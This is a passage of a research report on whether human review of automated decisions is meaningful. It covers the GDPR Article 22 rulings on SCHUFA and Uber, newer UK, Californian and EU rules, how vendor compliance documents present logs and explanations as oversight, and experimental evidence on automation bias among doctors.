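In some organisations a person makes the final decision but almost always follows a score. The CJEU considered this arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually known as the SCHUFA judgment after the private German agency that produced the score. SCHUFA estimates how likely people are to repay a loan and sells these estimates to banks and other businesses.

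A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the case, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked the agency for the data it held on her and asked it to erase some entries that she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and described its method in broad terms, but it cited trade secrecy and refused to disclose which factors it used and how it weighted them. It added that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the actual decisions.

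The data protection authority in the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing a score could itself be an automated decision. On 7 December 2023 the CJEU answered that it could, if the business receiving the score "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract.

The CJEU held that "decision" was broad enough to include calculating a probability. SCHUFA's scoring was clearly automated. The Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases, so the scoring also affected people significantly.

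The CJEU also wanted to close a gap in people's protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not owe the borrower the extra information the GDPR requires about automated decisions. The bank might owe it but generally wouldn't have it. Treating the score as a decision let the borrower get the information from SCHUFA, which did have it.

It also meant that SCHUFA needed one of the exceptions in Article 22. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that German law provided one, because the relevant statute regulated the use of scores but not their production.

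The bank's employees may well have had the authority to approve a loan despite a low score. *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024), a study of European rulings on automated decisions, reports that Advocate General Pikamäe, the CJEU's adviser in the case, argued that the score tended to predetermine the bank's decision and so made the bank's own step a formality. The CJEU reached the same result without examining how any particular employee had handled an application.

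The judgment is hard to apply elsewhere. The score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about how banks behave (Verfassungsblog, 2023), and the CJEU had no reason to say what would follow if banks refused, for example, 60 per cent of applicants with low scores.

In 2020, before SCHUFA, the district court in The Hague ruled on SyRI, a Dutch government system that produced reports on people who might be committing benefit fraud. According to Biber, the court found that a report significantly affected a person's private life, but didn't decide whether the report was an automated decision under the GDPR. Instead, it struck down the legislation behind SyRI on human rights grounds. After SCHUFA, a court in a similar case would probably have to ask how strongly investigators relied on the reports.

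The benefits office might try to avoid Article 22 by having the software send only a score and leaving the suspension to the officer. If she suspended almost every claim with a high score, the family could rely on SCHUFA to argue that the score was the real decision. The comparison isn't perfect, because the CJEU was worried about a gap between an agency and a bank, whereas here one office would control both steps. But the family could also cite the guidelines, because an officer who routinely applies scores has no actual influence on the result.

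### Uber: evidence that somebody was deciding

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had to decide whether people who supposedly had the power to intervene had really used it. On 4 April 2023, it ruled in three cases brought by drivers against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. TaxiPoint, a trade news site, reports that four drivers challenged Uber's decision to dismiss them, six others wanted personal data from Uber, and three wanted it from Ola.

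Uber had deactivated the four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, so they could no longer work through its app. It told the court that its software only detected possible fraud and that two members of a risk team made the final decision. Internal protocols required them to examine other facts to confirm the fraud or rule it out. De Clercq, a Dutch law firm, reports that the two employees had to agree, and that the lower court had accepted this as meaningful human intervention.

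The appeal court disagreed about three of the drivers. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, another law firm's account of the case, Uber hadn't explained how the employees had influenced the decisions. The court also saw no evidence that Uber had contacted these drivers or let them give their side.

Uber also said in its own privacy statement that it made automated decisions when it deactivated users it had identified as fraudulent. Its messages to the drivers mentioned no specific conduct. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the ruling, adds that there were no examples or figures of cases in which the risk team had based its decision on a conversation with a driver after a temporary block. The court concluded that Uber had not shown the team's work to be "much more than a purely symbolic act".

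The fourth driver lost. Uber had interviewed this driver before the deactivation, and the court thought this made actual human intervention plausible enough.

The risk team's location in Kraków, which the court noted, is weak evidence because a reviewer can read a file from another country. The missing examples matter more, because a team that really investigated fraud signals should have been able to describe some investigations. The interview with the fourth driver is only moderately good evidence. It shows that somebody looked beyond the software's output, but that person might already have made up their mind.

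Uber said its employees could have cleared a driver, which the case officer can't do. The court didn't find that they lacked this authority, but Uber lost because it couldn't show that they had used it. An organisation that relies on its protocols alone therefore takes a considerable risk.

The court held that Uber had breached Article 22 in the three successful drivers' cases and had wrongly refused to give those drivers information about the automated decisions. According to Eurofound (2023), a court found in October 2023 that Uber had failed to comply, and the company owed €584,000 in penalties.

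### What a driver can lose when a person decides

The GDPR gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions. The Amsterdam court also ruled that this right covers only solely automated decisions. In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on all three rulings, Metikoš (2023) objects that the GDPR's text also allows a broader reading. In 2020, the Austrian data protection authority had granted a request for this information even though the decision wasn't solely automated.

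Under the narrow reading, evidence that a human took the decision weakens a person's claim to an explanation of the software. The fourth driver's interview was such evidence. The other three drivers were entitled to learn which factors Uber had considered and, in aggregate, how it had weighted them. Metikoš argues that people need an explanation whenever an algorithm has played a crucial part, even if a person took the final decision. When he wrote, the proposed AI Act gave the people affected no such right, but Article 86 of the final version does for many decisions based on high-risk systems.

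The rulings on access to data covered decisions far more routine than dismissals. Biber reports that the court also treated assigning rides, setting prices, rating drivers and calculating fraud scores as automated decisions. No company could have two employees discuss every ride. The Article 29 Working Party accepts that routine human involvement can be impractical when there is a lot of data, and that automation may then be necessary for a contract. A collective claim against Uber may test the limits of this reasoning. According to a document published by Rechtspraak, the Dutch judiciary, the claimants argue that Uber's automated pay and ride allocation break Article 22 and that no exception applies.

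In August 2026 the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over other automated decisions about drivers. The case began with a 2020 complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), an announcement by the French data protection authority, reports that Uber had deactivated accounts temporarily over suspected fraud, and temporarily or permanently over low customer ratings. The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* reports that Uber will appeal, and that only Meta has received a larger fine under the GDPR.

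The fine shows how expensive a breach can be, but it is little help in distinguishing symbolic involvement from real involvement, because the regulator found no human intervention at all. The 2023 ruling, by contrast, concerned a team that Uber said had reviewed each case. *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* (Hennis, 2026) reports that Uber now says people take part in these decisions and drivers can challenge them. If so, a future dispute could be about the quality of that review.

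Hennis also points out that Article 22 doesn't divide its duties between provider and deployer as the AI Act does. It applies to whichever organisation makes the decision about a person. The benefits office therefore couldn't excuse itself by showing that its supplier had left out the "lift suspension" button. After SCHUFA, a supplier may also be bound by Article 22 if it calculates the scores itself and the office draws strongly on them.

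Some countries set stricter limits for public authorities. Biber describes a 2019 case about software that had assigned thousands of teachers in Italy to the wrong posts. An administrative court in Lazio held that automation could have only an auxiliary role in public decisions. Germany doesn't let automated systems make administrative decisions that require discretion. The German rule might not help the family in the example, since the number of flats in a building is a question of fact.

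### Newer laws in the UK, California and the EU

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful" human involvement in taking it. Anyone assessing whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. The Act doesn't list the powers a reviewer needs, but it lets ministers make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement.

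The Act also relaxes the rules for organisations whose human reviewer is only an onlooker. An organisation no longer needs one of the narrow exceptions in the old Article 22 to make a significant decision this way, unless the decision uses sensitive data, such as health data. It must still tell people about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Someone with the power to change the decision therefore has to be available afterwards, even if nobody took part in making it.

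California's rules on automated decision-making technology cover businesses that use personal information to make significant decisions, for example about jobs, loans or housing. A decision counts as having human involvement only if the person making it knows how to interpret and use the system's output, reviews and analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. The rules took effect on 1 January 2026, and businesses already using the technology for these decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

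An officer with a comment box would clearly fail the Californian definition, and so would a manager who had the authority to change a decision but never analysed the output. As under Article 22, a business that meets the definition avoids other duties, because the rules do not treat its system as automated decision-making technology. People then lose the related rights to notice, to an explanation and, in some cases, to opt out. This gives businesses a reason to exaggerate what their reviewers do.

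The EU's Platform Work Directive, which covers companies such as Uber, separates the right to information from the power to change decisions. Workers have a right to know that a platform uses automated systems and which main factors those systems use. The platform must also have enough staff to oversee the effects of individual decisions, and these staff need the competence, training and authority to do so, including to override an automated decision. The platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing this job. The leaked draft of the AI Act contained a similar protection, but the final Act does not.

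The directive requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. Workers can also ask for a review of such a decision, and the platform has to reply within two weeks. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, including its best-known measure, a presumption that platform workers are employees. *The EU Platform Work Directive* (Bastiaansen and Bruccoleri, 2026) describes this presumption as rebuttable and reports that the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in January 2026 that Uber drivers are independent contractors. The ruling matters less for oversight, because the directive's rules on automated decisions protect self-employed drivers too.

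| Law | Information for the reviewer | Authority | Competence | Time | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, with guidelines and the Uber ruling | All relevant data | To change the decision | Required | Not specified | The court looked for it |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified, though involvement must be "meaningful" |
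| California's rules | The output and other relevant information | To make or change the decision | Must know how to interpret the output | Not specified | Must actually review and analyse the output |
| Platform Work Directive | Not specified; workers have their own rights | To override | Required, with training | Enough staff | Platform must regularly evaluate the effects of decisions |

Only the GDPR or its UK counterpart could apply to the benefits office, which is neither a Californian business nor a work platform. But the case officer would fail every test in the table that requires authority. She would probably fail the UK test too, because involvement that cannot affect a decision is hard to call meaningful.

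If the office let her lift suspensions, she would have the authority, and her knowledge of the building suggests that she is competent. Time could still be a problem, because reviewing four hundred suspensions in a 35-hour week would leave her about five minutes for each, and none of these laws sets a minimum review time. To satisfy a court like the one in Amsterdam, the office should also keep records of how she used that authority. A note that she checked the address with the landlord on Wednesday and restored the payment on Thursday would be much better evidence than a protocol that told her to consider all the facts.

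## How does compliance documentation present visibility as oversight?

Compliance documents often list ways of seeing a decision and ways of changing one together as "human oversight", without making clear which is which. Ten documents from seven software vendors describe twenty features that bear on oversight, and half of these only show something. Of the ten that can change something, only three clearly let the person reviewing a case change the outcome for the individual. All three do so through the ordinary choice to advance or reject a job applicant.

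The benefits office would read documents like these before buying new software. If it mistook a good log for a working override, it could pay for a new system that still didn't let the case officer change a decision.

### Ten documents from seven vendors

The ten documents, dated December 2025 to August 2026, come from online searches for public material on vendors' own websites. Hiring software is over-represented, and vendors who advertise their compliance with Article 14 are easier to find than vendors who never mention it. A sample this small can't show how common any practice is across the industry.

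Four of the vendors sell hiring software. talentsconnect's *Instructions for Use*, a manual for software that scores CVs, has a section on Article 14. Workday (2026) documents HiredScore, which grades applicants from A to D. Workday also has a datasheet for buyers, *Responsible AI with HiredScore*, and a release note about a new way of grading, *Wednesday, 5th August* (2026). Dayforce also gives applicants letter grades, which it explains in two pages of its recruiting guide, *View Candidate Grades* (2025) and *Configure the Candidate Grade Enabled Client Property* (2026). Eightfold has written a guide to the AI Act for HR leaders.

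The other three vendors address companies with compliance duties. CreditOnline's *Is Your Credit AI Actually Compliant?* (2026) advertises software for managing loans. WalkMe, whose product adds prompts and guidance to other firms' applications, published *AI Human Oversight* (2026), a guide to Article 14. Regly, which sells compliance software to financial technology firms, published *EU AI Act Article 14 Explained* (2026).

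These documents show what vendors claim about their products, but they are unreliable guides to the law. WalkMe, for example, says Article 14 places its duties on deployers, when the article mainly binds providers. WalkMe updated its guide on 29 July 2026 but still gave the old start date of 2 August 2026.

The table codes each feature on five questions. "Before" means before someone rejects or advances an applicant, or before a loan decision takes effect. Workday and Dayforce mostly describe these functions as ordinary product features, but their customers would have to rely on them for oversight.

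| Feature | Shows or changes? | Who holds it? | Before or after the effect? | Does using it alter the outcome? | On by default? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| talentsconnect: breakdown of each score | Shows | Recruiter | Before | No | Yes |
| talentsconnect: warnings about biased judgement | Shows | Recruiter | Before | No | Yes |
| talentsconnect: authority to progress any candidate | Changes | Recruiter | Before | Yes | Yes |
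| talentsconnect: fault reports by email | Shows | Recruiter sends, vendor decides | Either | Later scores, perhaps | Yes |
| Workday: explanation of each grade | Shows | Recruiter | Before | No | No |
| Workday: log of how the system graded | Shows | Unclear | After | No | Unclear |
| Workday: advance or reject a candidate | Changes | Recruiter or hiring manager | Before | Yes | Unclear |
| Workday: change a grade and give a reason | Changes | Recruiter | Before | Unclear | Unclear |
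| Workday: switch grading on or off | Changes | Administrator | Before | For all candidates' grades | Unclear |
| Workday: return to the older grading method | Changes | Workday Support, on request | Either | For all candidates' grades | No |
| Dayforce: report card for each grade | Shows | Reviewer | Before | No | No |
| Dayforce: assign a new grade | Changes | Reviewer | Before | Unclear | No |
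| Dayforce: switch grading on or off | Changes | Administrator | Before | For all candidates' grades | Grading starts off |
| CreditOnline: "Audit Vault" | Shows | Lender | After | No | Yes |
| WalkMe: prompt with required acknowledgement | Shows | Reviewer | Before | No | No |
| WalkMe: one-click flag or override | Changes | Reviewer | Before | Depends on the other application | No |
| WalkMe: record of each review | Shows | Customer | After | No | No |
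| Eightfold: calibrate the model for a job | Changes | Recruiter or hiring manager | Before | For all candidates for that job | Unclear |
| Eightfold: advance or reject a candidate | Changes | Recruiter or hiring manager | Before | Yes | Unclear |
| Regly: tools for policies, reviews and records | Shows | Compliance team | Either | No | Unclear |

The recruiter has the three clear powers over an individual case because this software, unlike the benefits office's, only gives advice, so she can ignore a score she disagrees with. But she can do this only for candidates she reviews. Workday lets recruiters sort and filter applicants by grade, and calls grades the most efficient way to screen. If a recruiter with three hundred applicants never opens the applications graded D, she has in effect rejected those candidates on the grade alone. A court might then ask, as the CJEU did about SCHUFA, how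 strongly the employer draws on the grade.

### What vendors offer in place of a control

The most common substitute for a veto is a log. CreditOnline accepts that a credit officer needs to be able to overrule the software, and that clicking "approve" isn't enough. But its advertised solution is the Audit Vault, which it compares to a flight recorder. For every score, the vault stores the data, the model version, the main reasons and an entry on oversight: "Who was the assigned human monitor, and what did they see?" CreditOnline doesn't list what the monitor could do. In the benefits office, such a vault would record the case officer looking at a suspension she couldn't lift.

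Workday lists logging among HiredScore's "bias removal methods", on the grounds that it lets people inspect and defend the system's decision-making. A log could help an auditor find a bias, but somebody would still have to remove it. EPC Group's *EU AI Act Microsoft Tenant Compliance*, a consultancy's guide to Microsoft products, also lists a requirement to "log inputs/outputs for review" under "Human oversight controls", alongside two kinds of approval gate. deepc's *How the EU AI Act Affects Radiology AI* is more careful. It recommends making logs "accessible for oversight" as a supplement to having radiologists review the AI's output.

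Vendors also offer explanations where a reviewer needs the right to reject the system's output. Eightfold's *AI you can trust* says that, beyond a match score, "we provide the why". Workday now uses a large language model to compare each qualification in a job advert with the applicant's CV, and shows recruiters which requirements the applicant met, how that affected the grade and where the evidence is. These explanations could be very useful to a recruiter who suspects a mistake, but only if she can disregard the grade, and neither gives her that right. Openlayer, which sells tools for testing AI, acknowledges that a lender could give a rationale for a credit score that satisfies the GDPR and still fail Article 14 if no qualified reviewer can "actually intervene" before the score takes effect.

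Some alerts come with no action attached. IBM's *Trustworthy AI*, an undated product page, suggests that lenders "Monitor with alerts to proactively detect risks" and so avoid unfair or inaccurate decisions. Someone has to act on an alert to prevent a bad decision, but IBM doesn't specify who or how in its description of this use. talentsconnect does attach an action to its fault reports. Recruiters who notice a suspicious pattern must email the company with candidate IDs and screenshots, and it reviews reports within five business days. This process is reasonable for a fault that affects many candidates over several months. It wouldn't help the family in the example, because a report sent on Tuesday might not be read until the following Tuesday, after the rent was due.

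Reviewers are sometimes able to comment on a decision instead of overriding it, as in the benefits office. KNIME, which makes data analysis software, describes a credit-scoring process with a "human, reason, record" audit trail that ends in "annotated human review". KNIME also mentions a human sign-off, but the reviewer can stop a score only if the process waits for that sign-off; otherwise the annotation is only a comment.

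Workday's "Change Grade" function is ambiguous in the same way. When a recruiter changes a grade and gives a reason, both appear in a tooltip, the small box shown when someone points at an item on the screen. The entry for this function describes no other effect. The new grade could easily decide who gets an interview if it also moves the candidate up the sorted list, but if it appears only in the tooltip, it is just a comment.

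WalkMe recommends a "one-click way to flag or override" an output, which treats a flag as similar to an override even though a flag only passes on information. WalkMe also says its product works "without changing the underlying AI system itself", so clicking "override" can affect the outcome only if the underlying application accepts the correction. If a benefits office's existing software didn't accept corrections, the office could install WalkMe's prompts and record overrides without restoring anyone's rent support.

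Other products do give customers control over the AI, but an administrator holds it. Dayforce leaves AI grading off until someone turns it on in the recruiting setup. Workday puts the equivalent switch in the settings for a customer's whole account. An employer that has adopted Workday's new grading method can return to the old one and have applicants regraded, but Workday asks it to arrange this through customer support. Each company can therefore truthfully tell a regulator that its customers can switch the AI off, even though a recruiter who spots a wrong grade can't do so and the administrator may never look at a candidate.

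There can be good reasons for this. Dayforce's *How Candidate Grades Are Determined* (2025) tells users that they can't modify the factors behind the grades, and that this is "by design", to keep grading consistent and reduce bias. A recruiter who could adjust the factors might well favour people like herself. But the restriction makes it more important that she can correct an individual grade and that somebody hears about faults in the factors.

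### Documents that describe real controls

The talentsconnect manual is probably the best of the ten. It states that the software does not "trigger, constrain, or automate" any step in hiring, and that recruiters have "full authority to progress any candidate" whatever the software predicts. Before moving a candidate down the list because of a low score, recruiters must compare the software's list of missing skills with the CV, since the software may have missed a synonym or a skill mentioned under work experience. They can also correct the system's input by uploading a text version of a scanned CV that was hard to read, which gives a more reliable score.

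Dayforce lets a reviewer who disagrees with a grade assign a new one. Recruiters' ordinary decisions can also change the system over time. According to Dayforce, the AI learns from which candidates a company moves forward and which it declines without an interview, usually once a job has about 20 examples of each. This resembles what Baum and Laux call asynchronous correction, though recruiters may not realise they are doing it. One weakness is that if recruiters mostly follow the grades, the AI will learn from decisions it has already influenced.

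A smaller hiring vendor, Talara, claims that "a human approves every consequential decision" in its product. If this is true, the reviewer is in the loop, and Talara's log records the use of the reviewer's power to approve decisions rather than substituting for it.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a tool for human review separately from its service for reading identity documents. AWS's *Amazon Textract AnalyzeID*, which covers that service, leaves customers to "assess the need for human oversight" and arrange reviewers as needed. They can use the separate tool, Amazon A2I, which AWS says lets reviewers "step in when a model is unable to make a high confidence prediction". A2I gives reviewers a way to intervene, but a customer has to choose it and set it up. A review triggered only by low confidence would also miss high-confidence errors, though AWS offers ongoing audits of predictions.

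WalkMe, whose own override depends on other people's software, offers some of the best advice on controls. It recommends that companies build and test an override instead of just describing it, and that a reviewer be able to complete it in three steps or fewer without special access. The case officer's comment box would not meet these recommendations, nor would a "lift suspension" button that only an administrator could press.

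A manual can show that a control exists, but not whether anyone uses it. Workday gives employers a report on how recruiters use HiredScore. The report counts the days recruiters are active in the software and the share of status changes they make there. None of its definitions covers how often recruiters change a grade or advance a candidate with a D. An employer could have 100 per cent "adoption" by this measure even if no recruiter had ever disagreed with the software.

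### Humanwashing

In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) use the title word, modeled on "greenwashing", for misleading language that uses a human's presence to put a system in the best possible light without disclosing its possible downsides. They mainly criticize the phrase "human in the loop", which they think conflates two different things.

The "loop" in "human in the loop" can mean a control loop or an information loop. In a control loop, like those in early diagrams of remotely operated robots, sensors send information to a controller, which sends instructions back to the machinery. A person in this loop can change what the robot does. An information loop only keeps a person informed, as when a colleague promises to "keep you in the loop" about a project and nobody expects you to do anything. The case officer is in an information loop, but a reader who sees "human in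 the loop" in the office's paperwork may well imagine a control loop.

Wilson and colleagues suggest that anyone who comes across the phrase should first ask whether the person is helping to train the system or taking part in its decisions. If it's the latter, they should ask what effect the person is supposed to have and whether there is any evidence of it. A human with no evident effect is probably there for humanwashing.

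The test works well on the benefits office, where the officer has no effect, but it is less fair to a new product. The talentsconnect manual, first issued in April 2026, contains no evidence that recruiters advance candidates with low scores, but the company could hardly have had much by then. The manual also openly devotes a section to the software's limitations, including its trouble with unusual job vocabulary. The lack of evidence justifies asking the vendor for some, but is by itself a weak reason to accuse it of humanwashing.

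Wilson and colleagues also go too far in claiming that AI decision systems have no real loop for a human to be in. They argue that, unlike in a robot, the outcome of a decision doesn't routinely flow back to the sources of the information. But Baum and Laux's definition of a human in the loop doesn't require such a circuit, and a recruiter using an advisory tool can meet it. The phrase "human in the loop" is misleading unless the writer briefly explains what the person can do.

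The paper is more persuasive about incentives. The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, which the Commission has withdrawn, excluded systems in which a human played a role, so companies had a reason to say that one did. Wilson and colleagues make a similar point about the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions. They also draw on Ben Green's argument that government policies on human oversight can legitimise flawed algorithms. Their paper is conceptual, though, and they have not yet carried out the surveys and workplace observation they propose.

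### Why vendors document visibility first

Humanwashing isn't the only explanation, because the AI Act also requires a lot of documentation, including the instructions for use described in the European Commission's *Article 13*. Eightfold had an external auditor review its instructions and reports that the auditor found all the required information. This check is sensible, but it shows buyers only that the description is complete, not whether recruiters can correct the software in practice.

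Documents and logs are also easier to check than people. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists adequate documentation among the things testers could verify by setting standards and thresholds. An inspector can confirm in a few minutes that a log exists and has no gaps. But the inspector can't tell whether a reviewer could have stopped a decision without knowing what the system would have accepted at that moment.

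Practitioners discussed this problem on a European Commission forum in June 2026. Phiri (2026), in *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, wrote that many organisations can show that someone recorded an override, but far fewer can show what the person saw or whether they could have intervened. Royce Priem replied that evidence that a person could still intervene depends on how engineers build the system, and that nobody can reconstruct it later from ordinary logs. Neither gave figures, and Phiri has since promoted a framework for recording this information. But Priem's reply fits the case officer's log, which records her comment but not that she had no way to act on it.

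Vendors also don't control what happens in a customer's office. DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026), a law firm's briefing, lists what the deployer decides: who reviews decisions, how much time they have, how they are trained, how the organisation measures their productivity and what happens when they disagree with the system. A vendor can't, for example, give benefits officers more time per case than their office allows. Eightfold accordingly calls compliance a "shared responsibility" with its customers.

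A vendor also cannot grant authority inside another organisation. When talentsconnect writes that recruiters have "full authority" to progress any candidate, it can only mean that the software won't stop them. If an employer told its recruiters to interview nobody with a score below 40 per cent, the manual's claim would be false there, through no fault of talentsconnect.

Haste may matter as well. ALTR's *Why Your AI Oversight Is Probably a Rubber Stamp* says that companies often build something that gives them a record and describe it as a control. ALTR doesn't blame bad intentions. It thinks companies usually set up these processes quickly to get a project approved, that the processes give risk committees "something concrete to point to", and that nobody later asks whether the reviewer can override anything. ALTR sells automatic controls on access to data, so it has a commercial interest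 in making human review look weak.

These explanations are good reasons for a vendor not to promise that oversight will work. They are much weaker reasons for not documenting what a control does, because the vendor built it. The provider of the benefits software can't decide which officers the office will trust to lift a suspension, but it can still write in the manual whether lifting one restores the payment, which accounts can do it, and how late in the week it will still work.

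## Does more information help people catch a system's errors?

More information helps people catch a system's errors if it gives them something to check the output against, but it can leave them worse off if it only makes the output more convincing. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, explanations sometimes made doctors more accurate overall, but there is little evidence that they helped doctors reject wrong answers. So even if the benefits office bought software with a working "lift suspension" button and a full explanation of every suspension, its case officers might still miss the wrong ones.

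### How automation bias works

Automation bias leads people to make two kinds of error, according to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on language models that check software for security flaws. People make errors of commission when they follow incorrect advice, and errors of omission when they miss a problem that the system didn't flag. Suppose the case officer can now lift suspensions. She would make an error of commission if she let the family's suspension stand because the software gave a plausible reason for it. She would make an error of omission if the software underpaid another family without raising an alert and she didn't notice.

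Psychologists first studied these errors in cockpits and control rooms. Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automating a process leaves the operator to watch for rare events, which people do badly. The operator also gets less practice at the task and so is less able to take over when the machine fails. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested people in a simulated flight task. Those with a very reliable but imperfect computer aid did worse at monitoring than those without one. People with the aid missed events when it didn't prompt them, and followed its advice even when that advice contradicted their training and other instruments that were always right.

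In 2010, Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed research from aviation, medicine and the military and explained both kinds of error as problems of attention. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), their analysis shows that people are especially likely to skip their own checks when under mental strain. An officer with four hundred suspensions to review has to ration her attention, and an obvious way to do that is to give less of it to the cases the software seems to have settled.

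She can then learn from experience to check less. Each time she skips a check and nothing bad happens, skipping the next one feels safer, which psychologists call learned carelessness. She may never find out which skipped checks would have caught an error, because when a family doesn't appeal, she gets no sign that the software was wrong.

Inattention can be a reasonable response to a good system. Suppose that 1 per cent of the four hundred weekly suspensions are wrong and that a thorough check takes twenty minutes. Checking them all would take her 133 hours and find four errors, or one every 33 hours. If 10 per cent were wrong, she would find one about every three hours. She therefore gains less from each hour of checking as the software improves. Checking could also do harm. If she mistakenly lifted 2 per cent of the correct suspensions, she would make about eight new errors a week while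 fixing at most four.

Checking is still worthwhile, because a family can lose its home if its payments are wrongly suspended, which is worse than the office losing some money when it wrongly lifts a suspension. But the office has to decide how much checking that difference justifies and give the officer enough time to do it. Otherwise, she will probably skim the cases and so decide for herself how much checking they get.

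An output can also influence people who don't simply accept it. In anchoring, a person starts from a number on the screen and adjusts it too little. If the software scores a claim's fraud risk at 90 out of 100, the officer may think this is too high and settle on 70, even though she would have said 20 without the score.

### Experiments before 2025

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes the design of the best-known medical experiment, a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues. In it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, to establish the system's credibility, but twelve of the next forty were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent. Expertise helped,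 but the share among very experienced readers still fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent.

The researchers had made up the suggestions, and users might soon stop trusting a real product that was wrong in twelve of forty cases. The study is strong evidence that wrong advice can mislead experts, but not of how often this happens in a hospital. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study from ordinary practice of heart recordings that software had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the label in a quarter of cases, and one patient in ten received unnecessary drugs as a result.

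In 2021, Jacobs and colleagues tested whether explanations help people catch a system's errors. They asked 220 clinicians to choose antidepressants for hypothetical patients, with recommendations from a machine-learning system. The recommendations didn't make the clinicians significantly more accurate. When a wrong recommendation came with a short, easily understood explanation, they did worse than they had on their own.

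Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), had 3,800 people estimate apartment prices with help from a model. Some could see how the model worked, while others saw only its predictions. Those who could see how it worked were less able to notice and correct its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. This is a problem for treating visibility as oversight, since catching mistakes is the main task of oversight.

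A fair objection to much of this research is that the participants had little reason to care. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The four without it all gave experts a task from their own work. This suggests that some experiments exaggerate the problem, though thirteen studies are too few to say by how much, and Dratsch's radiologists were also experts doing familiar work.

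### Doctors who check language models

The most encouraging recent result for explanations comes from radiology. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists twenty real cases each, with a short description and at least one scan per case. One group worked without AI, while the others saw a diagnosis from GPT-4, by now an old language model, in one of three formats, with the model's mistakes left in.

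| What the radiologists saw | Accuracy compared with no AI | How often they followed a correct diagnosis | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 5.0 points higher (not significant) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, ranked, with short reasons | 2.5 points higher (not significant) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 12.2 points higher | 91–94% | 30% |

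The ranges depend on whether the explanation was correct. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the model's errors. The table supports this when the reasoning is compared with the list of five. Doctors who saw the list may have thought it was complete and stopped considering other possibilities. But radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw almost no explanation.

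Their advantage over that group seems to have come instead from following correct diagnoses somewhat more often and from receiving more of them. The model was right in 80 per cent of cases when it reasoned step by step, against 75 per cent when it gave a bare answer. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases in which the model's correctness was the same in every format, the reasoning had no significant effect, though it still showed an advantage in another analysis that adjusted for the model's correctness. Only four of the twenty step-by-step diagnoses were wrong, so the experiment provides much less evidence about responses to bad advice than to good.

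The 2025 study *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that lists of diagnoses from language models helped less experienced physicians, but not specialists, diagnose rare blood diseases. It also reports that biased answers greatly reduced this benefit and that additional reasoning from the model didn't restore it.

One might expect training to help more. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a twenty-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

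The physicians with flawed recommendations scored 73.3 per cent for the quality of their diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9 per cent for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. Participants could ignore the recommendations, but about 70 per cent used them, according to NEJM Clinician. Twenty hours of training didn't fully protect physicians from the flawed recommendations. The trial can't show whether the training helped, because it had no untrained group.

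Checking a draft may be harder still, because the reviewer has to notice what is wrong with a text that already looks finished. PCMedProject's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues in which twenty primary care physicians each received eighteen patient messages with AI-written replies, four of which contained errors. The physicians could see and edit the full text of every draft. According to the medical reference service epocrates, 13 to 15 of the physicians missed each error. Medical Economics reports that all but one physician sent at least one reply containing an error.

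Reviewers can do much better than this. *For the record*, a review of software that turns medical consultations into notes, reports that human checking reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent, possibly because a clinician who was in the room can compare the note with what they remember. The errors that remain are often omissions, because the reader has to notice that something is missing. The second flat, which did not appear on the case officer's screen, is the same kind of omission.

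### Recruiters and lawyers

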